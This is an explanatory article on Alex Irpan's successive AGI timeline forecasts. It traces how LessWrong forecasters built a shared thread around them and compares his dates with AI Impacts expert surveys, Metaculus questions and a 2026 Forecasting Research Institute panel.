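# Alex Irpan's AGI timeline forecasts: how forecasters used them and how they compare

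## What did Irpan forecast, and why did he change his mind?

Alex Irpan is a machine-learning researcher at Google who has kept a personal blog, Sorta Insightful, since August 2015. He worked on robot learning for eight years and moved to Google DeepMind's AI safety team in the summer of 2024. His blog has two forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, published in August 2020 and January 2024. Both list a few years with a probability for each.

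People who forecast AI call such a list a timeline, and they often write it as three dates. The forecaster thinks the event has a 10% chance of happening by the first date, a 50% chance by the second (the median), and a 90% chance by the third. Someone who is very unsure will put the 10% and 90% dates far apart.

Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, defined AGI as an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at almost all (95% or more) economically valuable work. He preferred this definition because it focuses on what would change society most and leaves open how the system is built. In 2024 he clarified that AI would count if it did either 95% of every person's work or all the work of 95% of people. The definition includes physical work, so a system that could only do office work would not qualify.

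| Forecast made in | 10% chance by | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | not given | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2020 | 2035 | not given | 2045 | 2070 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |

Irpan reported his 2015 figures in the 2020 post, five years after making them. He warned readers not to expect an argument for the particular years, which came from "a gut feeling", as did the size of each shift. He invited readers to take his reasons and choose their own adjustment. His reasons explain why the dates moved and in which direction, but he did not calculate 2035 or 2045 from them.

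### What changed between 2015 and 2020

Irpan revised his forecast in 2020 partly because he thought he had been overconfident. He wrote that over five years, research had surprised him more often than it should have, in both directions. Unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, had improved much faster than he expected. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, had improved a little faster than he expected, and transfer learning, the reuse of skills from one task on another, had improved more slowly than he expected. Because of these surprises, he widened the gap between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35. He also disliked how lopsided his old forecast was, with five years between the 10% and 50% dates but twenty between the 50% and 90% dates.

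Surprises in both directions are a reason to widen a forecast, but not to make it earlier. Irpan kept the 90% date at 2070 and widened his range by moving its start ten years earlier, so he needed another reason for that change.

He found one of them in an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, which argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI, no moment when everybody could see it was close. Yudkowsky suggested that researchers see how hard it is to get anything working with their current tools and expect the same difficulty in future, forgetting that the tools will improve. Irpan decided that he had made this mistake. As a roboticist, he had used computer vision as a tool and benefited from its progress, and he had seen neural networks that learn their own image features replace hand-designed ones. Such improvements multiply, so if ten parts of the research process each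 get 1.26 times better, the whole process gets about ten times better without any single breakthrough. He thought this "deserved shaving off a few years".

A more technical worry was labelling, which Irpan had concluded would eventually hold the field back. Most of deep learning's successes around 2015 relied on supervised learning, in which people first label the training examples by hand. Producing ten times as many labels takes roughly ten times as many people, whereas building a model ten times larger does not. Published measurements disagreed about how much more data a larger model needs. Hestness and colleagues had found in 2017 that the best model size grows more slowly than the dataset (for image classification, as the dataset size to the power 0.573). By that measure, a model ten times larger needs 10^(1/0.573), or about 56 times, as much data. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020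 that the data needed grows only as model size to the power 0.74, or about 5.5 times for a model ten times larger. Irpan attributed the disagreement to how the experiments were set up. Kaplan's team fixed the computing budget and found it best to train a very large model briefly, whereas Hestness's team, as far as he could tell, trained every model until it stopped improving. He rounded the range to between 4 and 50 times, and even 4 times as much data would require a great deal of labelling.

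Unsupervised learning offered a way round this. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, on web text without anyone having to check each sentence, and several new methods were learning useful features from unlabelled images. Irpan stressed that unsupervised learning was not yet good enough, but it was closer than he had expected, which weakened what he had considered the main obstacle to progress.

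Irpan said he had already changed his estimates before people began experimenting with GPT-3, but that the model prompted him to write the post, which appeared within weeks of the first striking demonstrations. He found GPT-3's results better than expected, especially its ability to write simple code from a plain description. He also noted that it could attend to only a fixed length of text, needed careful prompting, and had no notion of intent, which he guessed would be much harder to add than it sounded.

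All of this rested on a change in Irpan's view of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. In 2015 he had guessed that half of the progress towards AGI would come from compute and half from better ideas. By 2020 he put the split at 65% compute and 35% ideas. He called this a "horrid simplification", because new ideas make hardware more useful and more hardware lets researchers try more ideas. He also disliked forecasts that compare computers with the human brain. The split still affects the dates, because AGI comes sooner if more of the progress comes from compute. The supply of ideas depends on the number of researchers, whereas consumers all over the world pay for faster hardware, and Irpan thought consumer demand was much the stronger force.

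The 2020 post ended with an exercise Irpan called "Trying Hard To Say No". Because it is easy to think of reasons why AGI can't arrive soon, the exercise is to assume that it does, write down the most believable story of how it happened, and see how hard that story is to reject. In his version, roughly, a company builds a tool on a model at least as large as GPT-3, and the tool makes people much more productive. Businesses pay for it, and the revenue buys hardware for larger training runs, which produce larger models and better tools. Meanwhile, one type of model learns to handle text, images and sound together, and researchers in many fields converge on the few methods that keep improving with scale.

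Irpan thought the story was unlikely because so many things had to go right, but still worth taking seriously. He thought its weak point was that unsupervised learning might work well only for language, which would mean he had been paying too much attention to the successes.

### What changed between 2020 and 2024

In January 2024, Irpan reviewed his old post passage by passage. Of the scenario he had considered unlikely, he wrote, "And then everything I thought was unlikely came true." ChatGPT had gone viral and attracted many competitors. He did not think it was a huge productivity booster, but people were willing to pay for it, and investors and technology companies were spending billions on chips and staff. It was less clear whether these services were profitable. Microsoft was reportedly losing $20 per user on its Copilot assistant, while the founder of the image generator Midjourney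 said his company was already profitable. Irpan guessed that most such services could make money but ran at a loss to grow. Either way, products were attracting funding for larger models, and in 2024 he took this as given.

Irpan was also surprised by next-token prediction, the method used to train GPT-3, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. In 2020 he had doubted that such a model could easily acquire anything like intent. But developers found that they could use the same method to train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and it would then follow instructions well enough to be useful. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, had shown that with this further training, a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3 could outperform the untuned GPT-3. Irpan credited himself with seeing that something important was happening at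 scale, but conceded that he had been wrong about how many new ideas would be needed to exploit it.

Hence the next step in his split, to 80% compute and 20% ideas.

Some seemingly important developments hardly changed his forecast. Research tools had improved about as he expected. He had not foreseen how many more people could do research once companies rented out access to their models, so he allowed for some speed-up from that. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" results had shown that, for a fixed amount of compute, a smaller model trained on more data does better. He thought this made products faster and cheaper to run but did little to improve what the best models could do. He admitted this was partly a guess, because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their figures.

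He then tried again to answer no, this time assuming that hardware would keep improving and asking whether the data would run out, since laboratories were already training on nearly everything on the public internet. He thought models could get around this limit by generating their own training data. Game-playing programs had done so through self-play, improving by competing against copies of themselves, but only in narrow settings with a clear score and a fast simulator. Irpan expected something similar to work for language models, though he could not say when, and he acknowledged that the case for fast progress depended heavily on it.

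Irpan gave the objections their own appendix, which sets one optimistic argument against several reasons for doubt. The optimistic argument is that people will work out how to scale models and that scaled models will solve the remaining problems. The objection most relevant to his definition of AGI is that 95% of valuable work includes physical tasks, while very little training data comes from acting in the physical world. Irpan, a roboticist, accepted that this lack of data probably does limit performance on real tasks, and hoped that models could generate it too. He had no specific answer to the worry that scaling might itself become an intractable research problem, but noted that the Apollo and Manhattan projects had managed to scale up. He asked sceptics in general to tell him when the scaling laws hit a wall, instead of explaining why they ought to. That is a reasonable reply to people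 who keep announcing a wall too early, but it leaves open how much more scaling AGI would require.

### Why the median stayed at 2045

In Irpan's 2024 forecast, the 10% date moved seven years earlier, while the 50% and 90% dates did not change. He explained this with two scenarios. In the first, the scaling hypothesis is true, so larger models with more compute and data reach AGI without many new ideas, and the remaining problems go away as the models grow. He wrote that AGI should not take that long in this case. In the second, scaling hits a limit short of AGI and the field has to find ideas far from its current methods, so AGI will "take a while".

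In 2020, Irpan gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, a 40% chance of arriving between 2035 and 2045, and a 50% chance of arriving later or never. In 2024, he moved fifteen percentage points from the middle period to the earliest, making them 25% each, and left the chance of AGI arriving later or never at 50%.

A rough formula shows when that makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that scaling suffices. The chance of AGI by year *t* is then

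*p* × S(*t*) + (1 − *p*) × N(*t*),

where S(*t*) is the chance of AGI by that year if scaling suffices and N(*t*) is the chance if it does not. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI almost certainly comes before 2045 if scaling suffices and almost certainly after 2045 if it does not. The chance of AGI by 2045 is then close to *p*, and a median of 2045 means that *p* is about one half. Now let the scaling path look quicker than it used to. S rises for 2028 and 2035 but was already near its ceiling in 2045, so the early dates move and the median stays where it was.

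A rise in *p* should move the median, but Irpan's account fits this less neatly. He also wrote that the evidence so far made the scaling hypothesis more likely to be true, which, other things equal, should have moved the 2045 median earlier. He may have thought that the slow path had become slower, or that the rise was too small to matter. He gave no figure for *p*, and because his dates came from gut feeling, there may be no more exact reasoning to find. Readers on forecasting forums later objected to both the shape of the forecasts and the definition of AGI behind them.

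### Since January 2024

Irpan (2024) announced in August that he was moving to AI safety. He expected superhuman AI within his lifetime and was not convinced that current methods of supervising models would work on it. He estimated about a 2% chance that AI "will wreck everything", based on a chain of conditional questions. He described his timelines as faster than the general public's but slower than those of people working directly on the leading language models, and said people had told him that a 10% chance in five years was crazy "in both directions". The 10% figure is very close to his January forecast, which suggests that he still held it.

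In the same post, Irpan gave the current paradigm a "low chance" of reaching superhuman AI, though a higher one than he was comfortable with. This sounds more doubtful than his January remarks about scaling, but the two statements are about slightly different things, since a system could match humans at most paid work without being superhuman. Still, his doubt is relevant for anyone who reads the January post as an endorsement of the scaling hypothesis.

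That December, Irpan (2024) discussed o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. He saw it as a new way to use compute, when the model is answering as well as in training, which fits his view that AI progress comes mostly from compute. He gave no new dates then, in August 2025, when he marked ten years of the blog (Irpan, 2025), or a year later, when he observed that AI was doing "increasingly concerning things" without obvious signs of slowing down (Irpan, 2026). His January 2024 figures are the latest found.

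## How did forecasting forums use his posts?

Irpan's 2020 post reached forecasters through LessWrong, a discussion site whose members often write about AI and forecasting. On 19 August 2020, a user called Vaniver posted a link to it there, with Irpan's old and new forecast dates and one line of reasons. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the site, shows 43 points and 20 comments for the link post, while the highest-scoring post of the same week had 198 points. The comments led directly to a public exercise in comparing timelines.

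### From a comment to a thread

One reader thought it odd to give AGI a 10% chance over the next fifteen years and then 40% over the ten after that. Another had missed this, looked again, and noticed that the 2015 forecast put 40% into five years. Somebody who worked on Elicit then plotted the figures and said the problem was much more obvious on a graph. Elicit, then an unfinished product of the research organisation Ought, drew a curve from the probabilities a user entered for each span of years.

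A commenter guessed that many people would revise their timelines if they saw them drawn, and others asked for a thread where everyone could post a curve. Amanda Ngo, who worked at Ought, opened one called *Forecasting Thread* with two LessWrong users, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben Pace. They required every answer to contain a forecast of when human-level AGI would arrive. Their example showed Irpan's forecasts, with a green curve for 2015 and an orange one for 2020. They offered extra credit for giving reasons, and for adding the curve of somebody the forecaster disagreed with and guessing where they disagreed.

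Irpan had wanted readers to use his reasons to choose their own dates. Forum participants borrowed his format, but they mostly argued from GPT-3, the physical limits of chips and the history of the field. Hardly anyone discussed his points about labelled data or research tools.

### What fourteen forecasts added up to

Fourteen people posted forecasts. In *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, Ngo (2020) combined them, weighting each by the votes its comment received. The combined forecast had a median of June 20, 2047 and a most likely date of November 2, 2033. The individual medians ranged from June 25, 2030 to after 2100.

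The median falls more than thirteen years after the most likely date because the participants made quite different assumptions about the future, which Ngo sorted into groups. They expected AGI between about 2023 and 2033 if current methods were enough, and between roughly 2035 and 2060 if the field needed a new paradigm. They expected it after 2100 or never if society decided against building it, a catastrophe intervened, or the problem was too hard. Combining these forecasts gives an early peak and a very long tail.

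The combined forecast's median of 2047 is close to Irpan's 2045, but the two probability distributions are quite different. A participant later estimated that the combined forecast was roughly 30% by 2036 and about 20% after 2100. Irpan had given 10% by 2035, and only 10% to everything after 2070, including never.

Ngo shared the combined dates "mostly for curiosity's sake", because people had answered different questions. For example, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The user datscilly used criteria from Metaculus, a website that aggregates forecasts on precisely worded questions. Tim Dettmers, who worked on very large language models, required that AGI make no "silly" mistakes.

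Dettmers gave two very different timelines that depended only on the definition of AGI. Under his strict definition, he thought ordinary computers would hit physical limits (heat, the size of atoms, the speed at which chips can exchange data) long before AGI. He therefore relied on quantum computers arriving around 2035 to 2037 and gave the rest of his probability to never. He added that if a system only had to beat people on average, even if it made stupid mistakes, his forecast would roughly match that of Ethan Perez, another participant, who gave a 25% chance that scaled-up current methods would reach AGI, probably by 2037. Averaging one of Dettmers's timelines with Shah's would not give a date for any particular definition of AGI.

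A commenter on Ngo's reflections made the same point, arguing that the numbers were not meaningful when AGI could be anything from a set of services replacing most menial jobs to a machine that does everything any human can. That seems right about the combined median, but it is too harsh on the exercise as a whole. The loose question showed which interpretations people had in mind, which Ngo counted as a benefit. The voting is a separate problem, because people vote for interesting comments as well as accurate ones. The fourteen participants were also volunteers on one website, not a representative sample of any group.

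### Whether the curves changed anyone's mind

Ngo and her colleagues had hoped that drawing the curves would help people find and resolve their disagreements. She counted two people who revised their forecasts in the thread, Pace and Perez, and several more elsewhere. Pace had put a 30% chance on humanity reaching a stable state where nobody can build AGI unilaterally. After a reader called this wildly optimistic, Pace cut it to 15%, which also included the chance that civilisation collapses. Perez raised his probability of no AGI this century from 5% to 15%.

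Perez later mixed his forecast with datscilly's. Datscilly had started from the rule that something has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. AI research dates from a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so it had lasted 64 years by 2020, and the rule puts the chance that AGI is still missing after *t* more years at 64/(64 + *t*). This gives a 25% chance of AGI within about 21 years, 50% within 64 and 75% within 192. Datscilly then adjusted for the possibility that machine learning simply scales to AGI. Someone at Ought built the mixture by giving 25% weight to Perez's scaling scenario, 60% to datscilly's forecast for the years before 2100, and 15% to later or never. Perez's median moved from 2046 to 2040. He thought the new curve represented his beliefs better, but worried that he was counting scaling twice, since datscilly's forecast arguably included it already.

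The standard format also made it easy to calculate bets. Kokotajlo gave AGI a 39% chance before 2030, while a participant writing as SDM gave it 5%. A reader suggested they bet at the midpoint, 22%, so that SDM would pay $78 if AGI came before 2030 and Kokotajlo would pay $22 if it didn't. Each would expect to gain $17 by his own estimate: 0.39 × 78 − 0.61 × 22 for Kokotajlo, and 0.95 × 22 − 0.05 × 78 for SDM. SDM was willing, but Kokotajlo pointed out that if he won he would either be dead or have much less need for money, so he saw the bet as a 61% chance of losing $22 and a 39% chance of gaining nothing.

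Ngo suggested a common structure for future threads. It resembles the formula for Irpan's two scenarios but adds a third case, in which something stops AGI. Irpan's explanation of his 2024 forecast has no such case, although he conceded in 2020 that AGI might never be viable.

### The shape of the forecasts

The original complaint is easiest to judge as a yearly rate. The table spreads each block of probability evenly over its years, and the last column gives the chance of AGI arriving in a given year if it hasn't arrived by then.

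| Forecast | Period | Chance in the period | Percentage points per year | Yearly chance if AGI has not yet come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2015–2045 | 10% | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| 2015 | 2045–2050 | 40% | 8 | 11.1% |
| 2015 | 2050–2070 | 40% | 2 | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 2020–2035 | 10% | 0.7 | 0.7% |
| 2020 | 2035–2045 | 40% | 4 | 5.7% |
| 2020 | 2045–2070 | 40% | 1.6 | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 2024–2028 | 10% | 2.5 | 2.6% |
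| 2024 | 2028–2035 | 15% | 2.1 | 2.6% |
| 2024 | 2035–2045 | 25% | 2.5 | 4.0% |
| 2024 | 2045–2070 | 40% | 1.6 | 6.2% |

The 2015 forecast is very hard to defend because it requires knowing, thirty years ahead, that AGI is four times as likely per year in the late 2040s as in the two decades after them. Irpan had already called it "absurdly skewed." One LessWrong commenter noticed this passage and still thought he had not corrected enough.

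The commenter had a point, because the 2020 forecast has a milder version of the same fault. The rate rises sixfold in 2035, though nothing in Irpan's essay suggests that things change that year. He may not have meant a sudden jump. Three dates fix only the average rates between them, so a smooth curve could also fit if it started very low and climbed steeply through the 2030s.

The drop from 4 percentage points a year to 1.6 after 2045 is consistent with the rest of the forecast, which gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives by then. If it hasn't, the chance of it arriving in each following year stays at about 6%. Only the early part of the forecast is odd, and the first commenter had objected to that part, arguing that AGI within fifteen years deserved substantially more than 10%.

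Irpan (2024) moved the same way, raising the chance of AGI by 2035 to 25%. His forecast now adds between 2 and 2.5 percentage points a year until 2045 (2 a year up to 2028, if we take literally his description of that date as "5ish years" away) and 1.6 a year after that, so most of the bump has gone. He attributed the change to the success of scaling and did not mention the LessWrong comments, so there is no sign that they persuaded him.

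On Irpan's account, a world without AGI in 2045 is probably on the slower of his two paths, which he expected to take a while. Yet his figures give that world an 80% chance of getting AGI in the following 25 years (40 of the remaining 50 percentage points). That seems high for the slower path, though it isn't a contradiction, since 25 years is a while. He kept 2070 through all three forecasts and said very little about why, so it looks like the least examined of his dates.

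### Compute and the meaning of 95%

Another LessWrong reader asked why Irpan gave AGI only a 10% chance by 2035 if he thought 65% of progress comes from compute. The reader estimated that by then a dollar would buy 20 to 100 times as much compute, and that training budgets could easily grow a thousandfold. Together, these would give the largest models 20,000 to 100,000 times as much compute. The reader concluded that Irpan was overrating the human brain as a computer.

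This can't be the explanation, because Irpan did not base his dates on the brain's computing power. The objection also doesn't establish how much progress AGI needs, since a 65% share describes only where progress comes from. If the other 35% consists of ideas nobody has had, a great deal of extra compute may not be enough.

Irpan was cautious about extrapolating from GPT-3. It had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-2, and he thought another hundredfold increase might well keep working. But the scaling laws published that year start to contradict each other at around 10^12 parameters, less than ten times the size of GPT-3. Irpan took this to mean that models would keep improving but at a different rate, and he did not think GPT-3 alone justified a radical change in his forecast.

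Kokotajlo drew a less cautious conclusion from the same consideration. He thought that if five more orders of magnitude of compute were enough for transformative AI, it would probably arrive within about five years. Irpan later moved some way towards the reader's position. In 2024 he raised his estimates of both compute's share of progress and the chance of AGI by 2035.

In the sharpest comment, a reader questioned the definition of AGI. Two hundred years ago most work was farming, the reader observed, and machines now do more than 95% of it, but nobody thinks that AGI has arrived. The reader considered several meanings of "95% of economically valuable work": 95% of national income going on computers, 95% unemployment, or computers doing 95% of the jobs that exist today. The last is hard to apply if jobs change so much that neither a person nor a machine is recognisably doing the old one.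 The reader suggested waiting to declare AGI until spending on compute reaches twenty times total wages, which is at least measurable, but admitted that this might never happen even with strongly superhuman AI, because cheap compute could do most of the work and still cost less than the people.

Irpan's definition can avoid some of this because it depends on what a system can do as well as a human, which neither unemployment nor spending settles. The farming example still applies, though, because the definition has no date for its list of tasks. If the list is from 1820, ordinary machinery comes close to qualifying. If the list keeps changing as people move into work that machines do badly, AGI by this definition comes later than it would with a list fixed in 2020.

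In 2024, Irpan clarified that a machine that does 95% of every job would qualify as AGI, even if it can't do all of any job. His clarification leaves open which year's jobs count.

### Who else took up the posts

Outside LessWrong, the thread spread further than the post that prompted it. In *AI safety research problems in the AI-GA framework*, an issue of his weekly Alignment Newsletter, Shah (2020) reported in one sentence that the thread collected forecasts for human-level AGI and had twelve so far. He gave opinions on several other items in the issue but not on this one, and did not name Irpan. On the EA Forum (the effective altruism movement's discussion site), a forecasting newsletter, an overview of forecasting by Ngo and a comment on a database of existential risk estimates all linked to Ngo's reflections, which are one step further removed from Irpan.

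Participants returned to the thread in later years to revise their forecasts in public, much as Irpan had revised his. Shah came back with a median of roughly 2045. Another forecaster moved their median from 2079 to around 2060, citing the potential for massive investment. A third, who had originally put the chance that AGI would never happen at 52%, wrote in March 2022 that they could now see a path to AGI by 2040 after many hours of conversation about the scaling hypothesis. These are fuller examples of people changing their minds than the two from 2020, partly because of the format, but none of the three forecasters cited Irpan as a reason.

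Lists of predictions mostly leave him out. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* runs from Alan Turing in 1950 to an interview with Elon Musk in 2023 and has no entry for Irpan, or for anyone between 2018 and 2020. The editors mention the LessWrong thread only in their notes on what the list is missing, where they say it "might be notable".

There is even less evidence that forums used the 2024 post. Best of AI's *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up (Again)* (2024), a summary on a site that collects AI links, appeared two days after the post. It repeats the dates, names the scaling hypothesis as the main reason for the change, and calls the 2020 figures his initial forecast, omitting the 2015 ones. The page includes no discussion. No substantial debate about the post has turned up on the EA Forum or on Hacker News, a popular technology forum, though there may have been some.

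For a few weeks in 2020, Irpan served as the model of a working researcher updating in public, but only on one website and mainly because his curve looked odd. There is little evidence that forecasters treated him as an authority then or later. Reviews of expert opinion have a reason to use other sources, since a researcher who volunteers his dates on a blog is highly self-selected. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a survey of thousands of published AI researchers to reduce selection effects.

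## How do his forecasts compare with expert surveys and Metaculus?

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led three surveys asking published AI researchers when machines will outperform people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the latest survey in the same month as Irpan's second post. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, two years later than Irpan's date of 2045. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. Irpan defines AGI by the work it can do, so it isn't obvious which of these dates to compare with his.

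### Who answered, and in what format

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They reached 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had covered only two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 respondents from those two answered much like the others, so adding venues probably doesn't explain why the forecast dates changed.

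People who reply to a survey about the future of AI may have unusual views on it. To limit this, the team kept the invitation vague. It also checked for bias and found none that would change the results much. The sample is far less self-selected than a group of fourteen volunteers on LessWrong.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team gave half the respondents probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for the years, which is how Irpan states his forecasts. It gave the other half dates 10, 20 and 40 years ahead and asked for the probabilities. It then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

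The two formats produced different answers even though the team assigned people to them at random. Respondents who supplied years put the 50% date 17 years ahead, or about 2040. Those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years ahead, or about 2057. Grace and colleagues did not know which format was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally and arrived at 2047. Irpan also supplied years, and his 50% date is about five years later than that of the respondents who did the same, though it is two years earlier than the combined date.

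### Three surveys beside three forecasts

In the surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to consider what is feasible rather than what companies adopt.

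The 2016 survey is the closest in date to Irpan's 2015 forecast. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061, while Irpan gave AGI a 10% chance by 2045 and a 50% chance by 2050. His median was eleven years earlier than theirs, but his 10% date was twenty years later. The later 10% date supports the LessWrong readers who found the early part of his curve strange.

There was no survey in 2020, so the closest comparison for Irpan's forecast from that year is the 2022 survey. The researchers' 10% date in that survey was 2029 and their median was 2060, while Irpan's dates were 2035 and 2045. His 10% date was six years later than theirs, but his median was fifteen years earlier. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' dates were 2027 and 2047. Three months later, Irpan published new dates of 2028 and 2045.

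Irpan's and the researchers' forecasts ended up almost the same, mainly because he changed his 10% date and they changed their median. His 10% date came forward by 17 years over his three forecasts, toward the researchers' 10% date, which stayed between 2025 and 2029. The researchers' median moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then jumped 13 years in little more than a year, toward the 2045 median Irpan had held since 2020.

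This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Irpan and the respondents were partly reacting to the same news, the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 over the previous year.

Irpan and the survey respondents also seem to have disagreed about what drives progress. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that the past decade had seen only half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and better algorithms. Respondents thought a slower fall in computing costs would have held AI back the most, and less research effort or algorithmic progress the least. Irpan also ranks compute above ideas. But the estimates for the five inputs were fairly close, which Grace and colleagues took as evidence against the common view that cheaper computing is the main driver. Irpan's split of 80% compute and 20% ideas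 is a strong version of that view. This is weak evidence against him, though, because so many people answered 0% or 100% that the team suspected some had misunderstood the question.

### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do them better and more cheaply than human workers. The 774 people who answered gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. For the HLMI question, which had 1,714 answers, the corresponding years were 2027 and 2047.

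The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the medians are 69 years apart, and they were more than 60 years apart in the two earlier surveys.

Grace and colleagues could not say why the answers differed, but they suggested several possible reasons. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues undisrupted. Respondents may also have considered physical work only in response to the word "occupation", or may have forecast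 when firms would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

The possibility about physical work matters most for Irpan, a roboticist whose definition of AGI includes such work. But the jobs that respondents expected to be automated last count against it. They most often named computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Respondents who were mainly worried about robots would presumably have named manual jobs such as plumbing.

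Irpan's 2024 clarification of his definition covers both framings, since AI can qualify either by tasks or by whole jobs. His definition is also easier to meet than either of the surveys', because it leaves out the last 5% of work, only requires machines to match people, and does not require them to be cheaper. A respondent with consistent views should therefore expect AGI in his sense before HLMI. His median of 2045 is two years earlier than the survey's median for HLMI, which is about what one would expect from someone who agrees with the researchers or is slightly more cautious. Compared with their answers to the occupation question, the same date is extremely optimistic. The survey's results don't show which description is right, because the researchers as a group gave incompatible answers to the two questions.

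Grace and colleagues wrote that such large effects from wording suggest that even the aggregate answers are not an accurate guide, and that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. One of the survey's forecasts already looks poor. Respondents expected it to take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but by July 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Wiblin (2026) covers this result in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

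### What Metaculus asks

Metaculus specifies tests instead of using vague words such as "task" and "occupation". Its two questions each ask when someone will publicly announce a single AI system that can pass every test on a list.

The easier question is about "weakly general" AI. As Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) summarises it, the system must pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human), score at least 600 on the SAT maths section, do well on language puzzles called the Winograd Challenge, and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It must do all this without excessive training data, and it can't be four separate programs stuck together.

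The harder question drops "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction-market site, reproduces the criteria:

- The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose it.
- It must be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions when given suitable robotic hardware.
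- It must average 90% on a large test of questions from many fields, with at least 75% in every field.
- It must solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

A public demonstration settles the question, and so does a credible statement by the developers or a vote by a small committee.

Metaculus' median has moved much more than Irpan's. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* opened on 18 January 2020 with a median of about 2050. The median seems to have been near 2032 in August 2020, when Irpan wrote his first post, and it was 2036 the following February. It then went back into the 2040s. By 2023, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, it had dropped from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. Some of the early swings probably came from having few forecasters, since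 the question started with about 20 and had 747 by 2023.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020, four days after the link to Irpan's post appeared on LessWrong, so he had no settled median to compare his forecast with. Its median was mid-2057 in 2022 and October 2031 in 2023. In January 2024, Irpan put his own median at 2045, well over a decade later than the 2023 Metaculus median, even though he had just announced that his timelines had sped up.

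The rapid shift towards earlier dates then stopped. The weakly general question was still open after January 2026, and its median on Metaculus moved from 2 May 2027 in July 2025 to 3 September 2027 in the second half of 2026. The median for the general question was then 8 November 2030.

Both questions are poor proxies for Irpan's AGI, mostly because they are too easy. A system could pass every test and be nowhere near doing 95% of economically valuable work. Playing Montezuma's Revenge, one of the tests, is not paid work. Even the general question has only one physical test, and a robot that can build a model car might still be useless to a builder or a nurse. The Turing tests are too strict in one way, because a system could do most jobs well while being easy to recognise as a machine. The first problem is probably the larger one, so Metaculus forecasters would probably give a later date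 for Irpan's event, but we can't tell from these questions how much later.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Two groups published forecasts in 2026 with dates more than twenty years apart, though for different milestones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others, together with superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record), between 20 April and 11 May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panel members forecast when a majority of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

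The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters said 2047.

Irpan's dates have no such assumption built in, so comparing the panel's 2050 directly with his 2045 makes the panel's date look too early. Multiplying the experts' figures by 0.8 gives a rough correction: a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The corrected 50% date is in the late 2050s. Spreading the probability evenly between Irpan's dates gives about 35% by 2039 and 58% by 2050. He clearly expects AGI sooner than the panel does, even though his definition includes physical work and theirs doesn't.

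There is some reason to think the panel underestimated the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. Experts and superforecasters both predicted about three and a half hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation organisation METR reported that a model from the AI company Anthropic had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. One short-term question is weak evidence about 2050, but this forecast seems too low, which would suggest that the panel's dates are too late.

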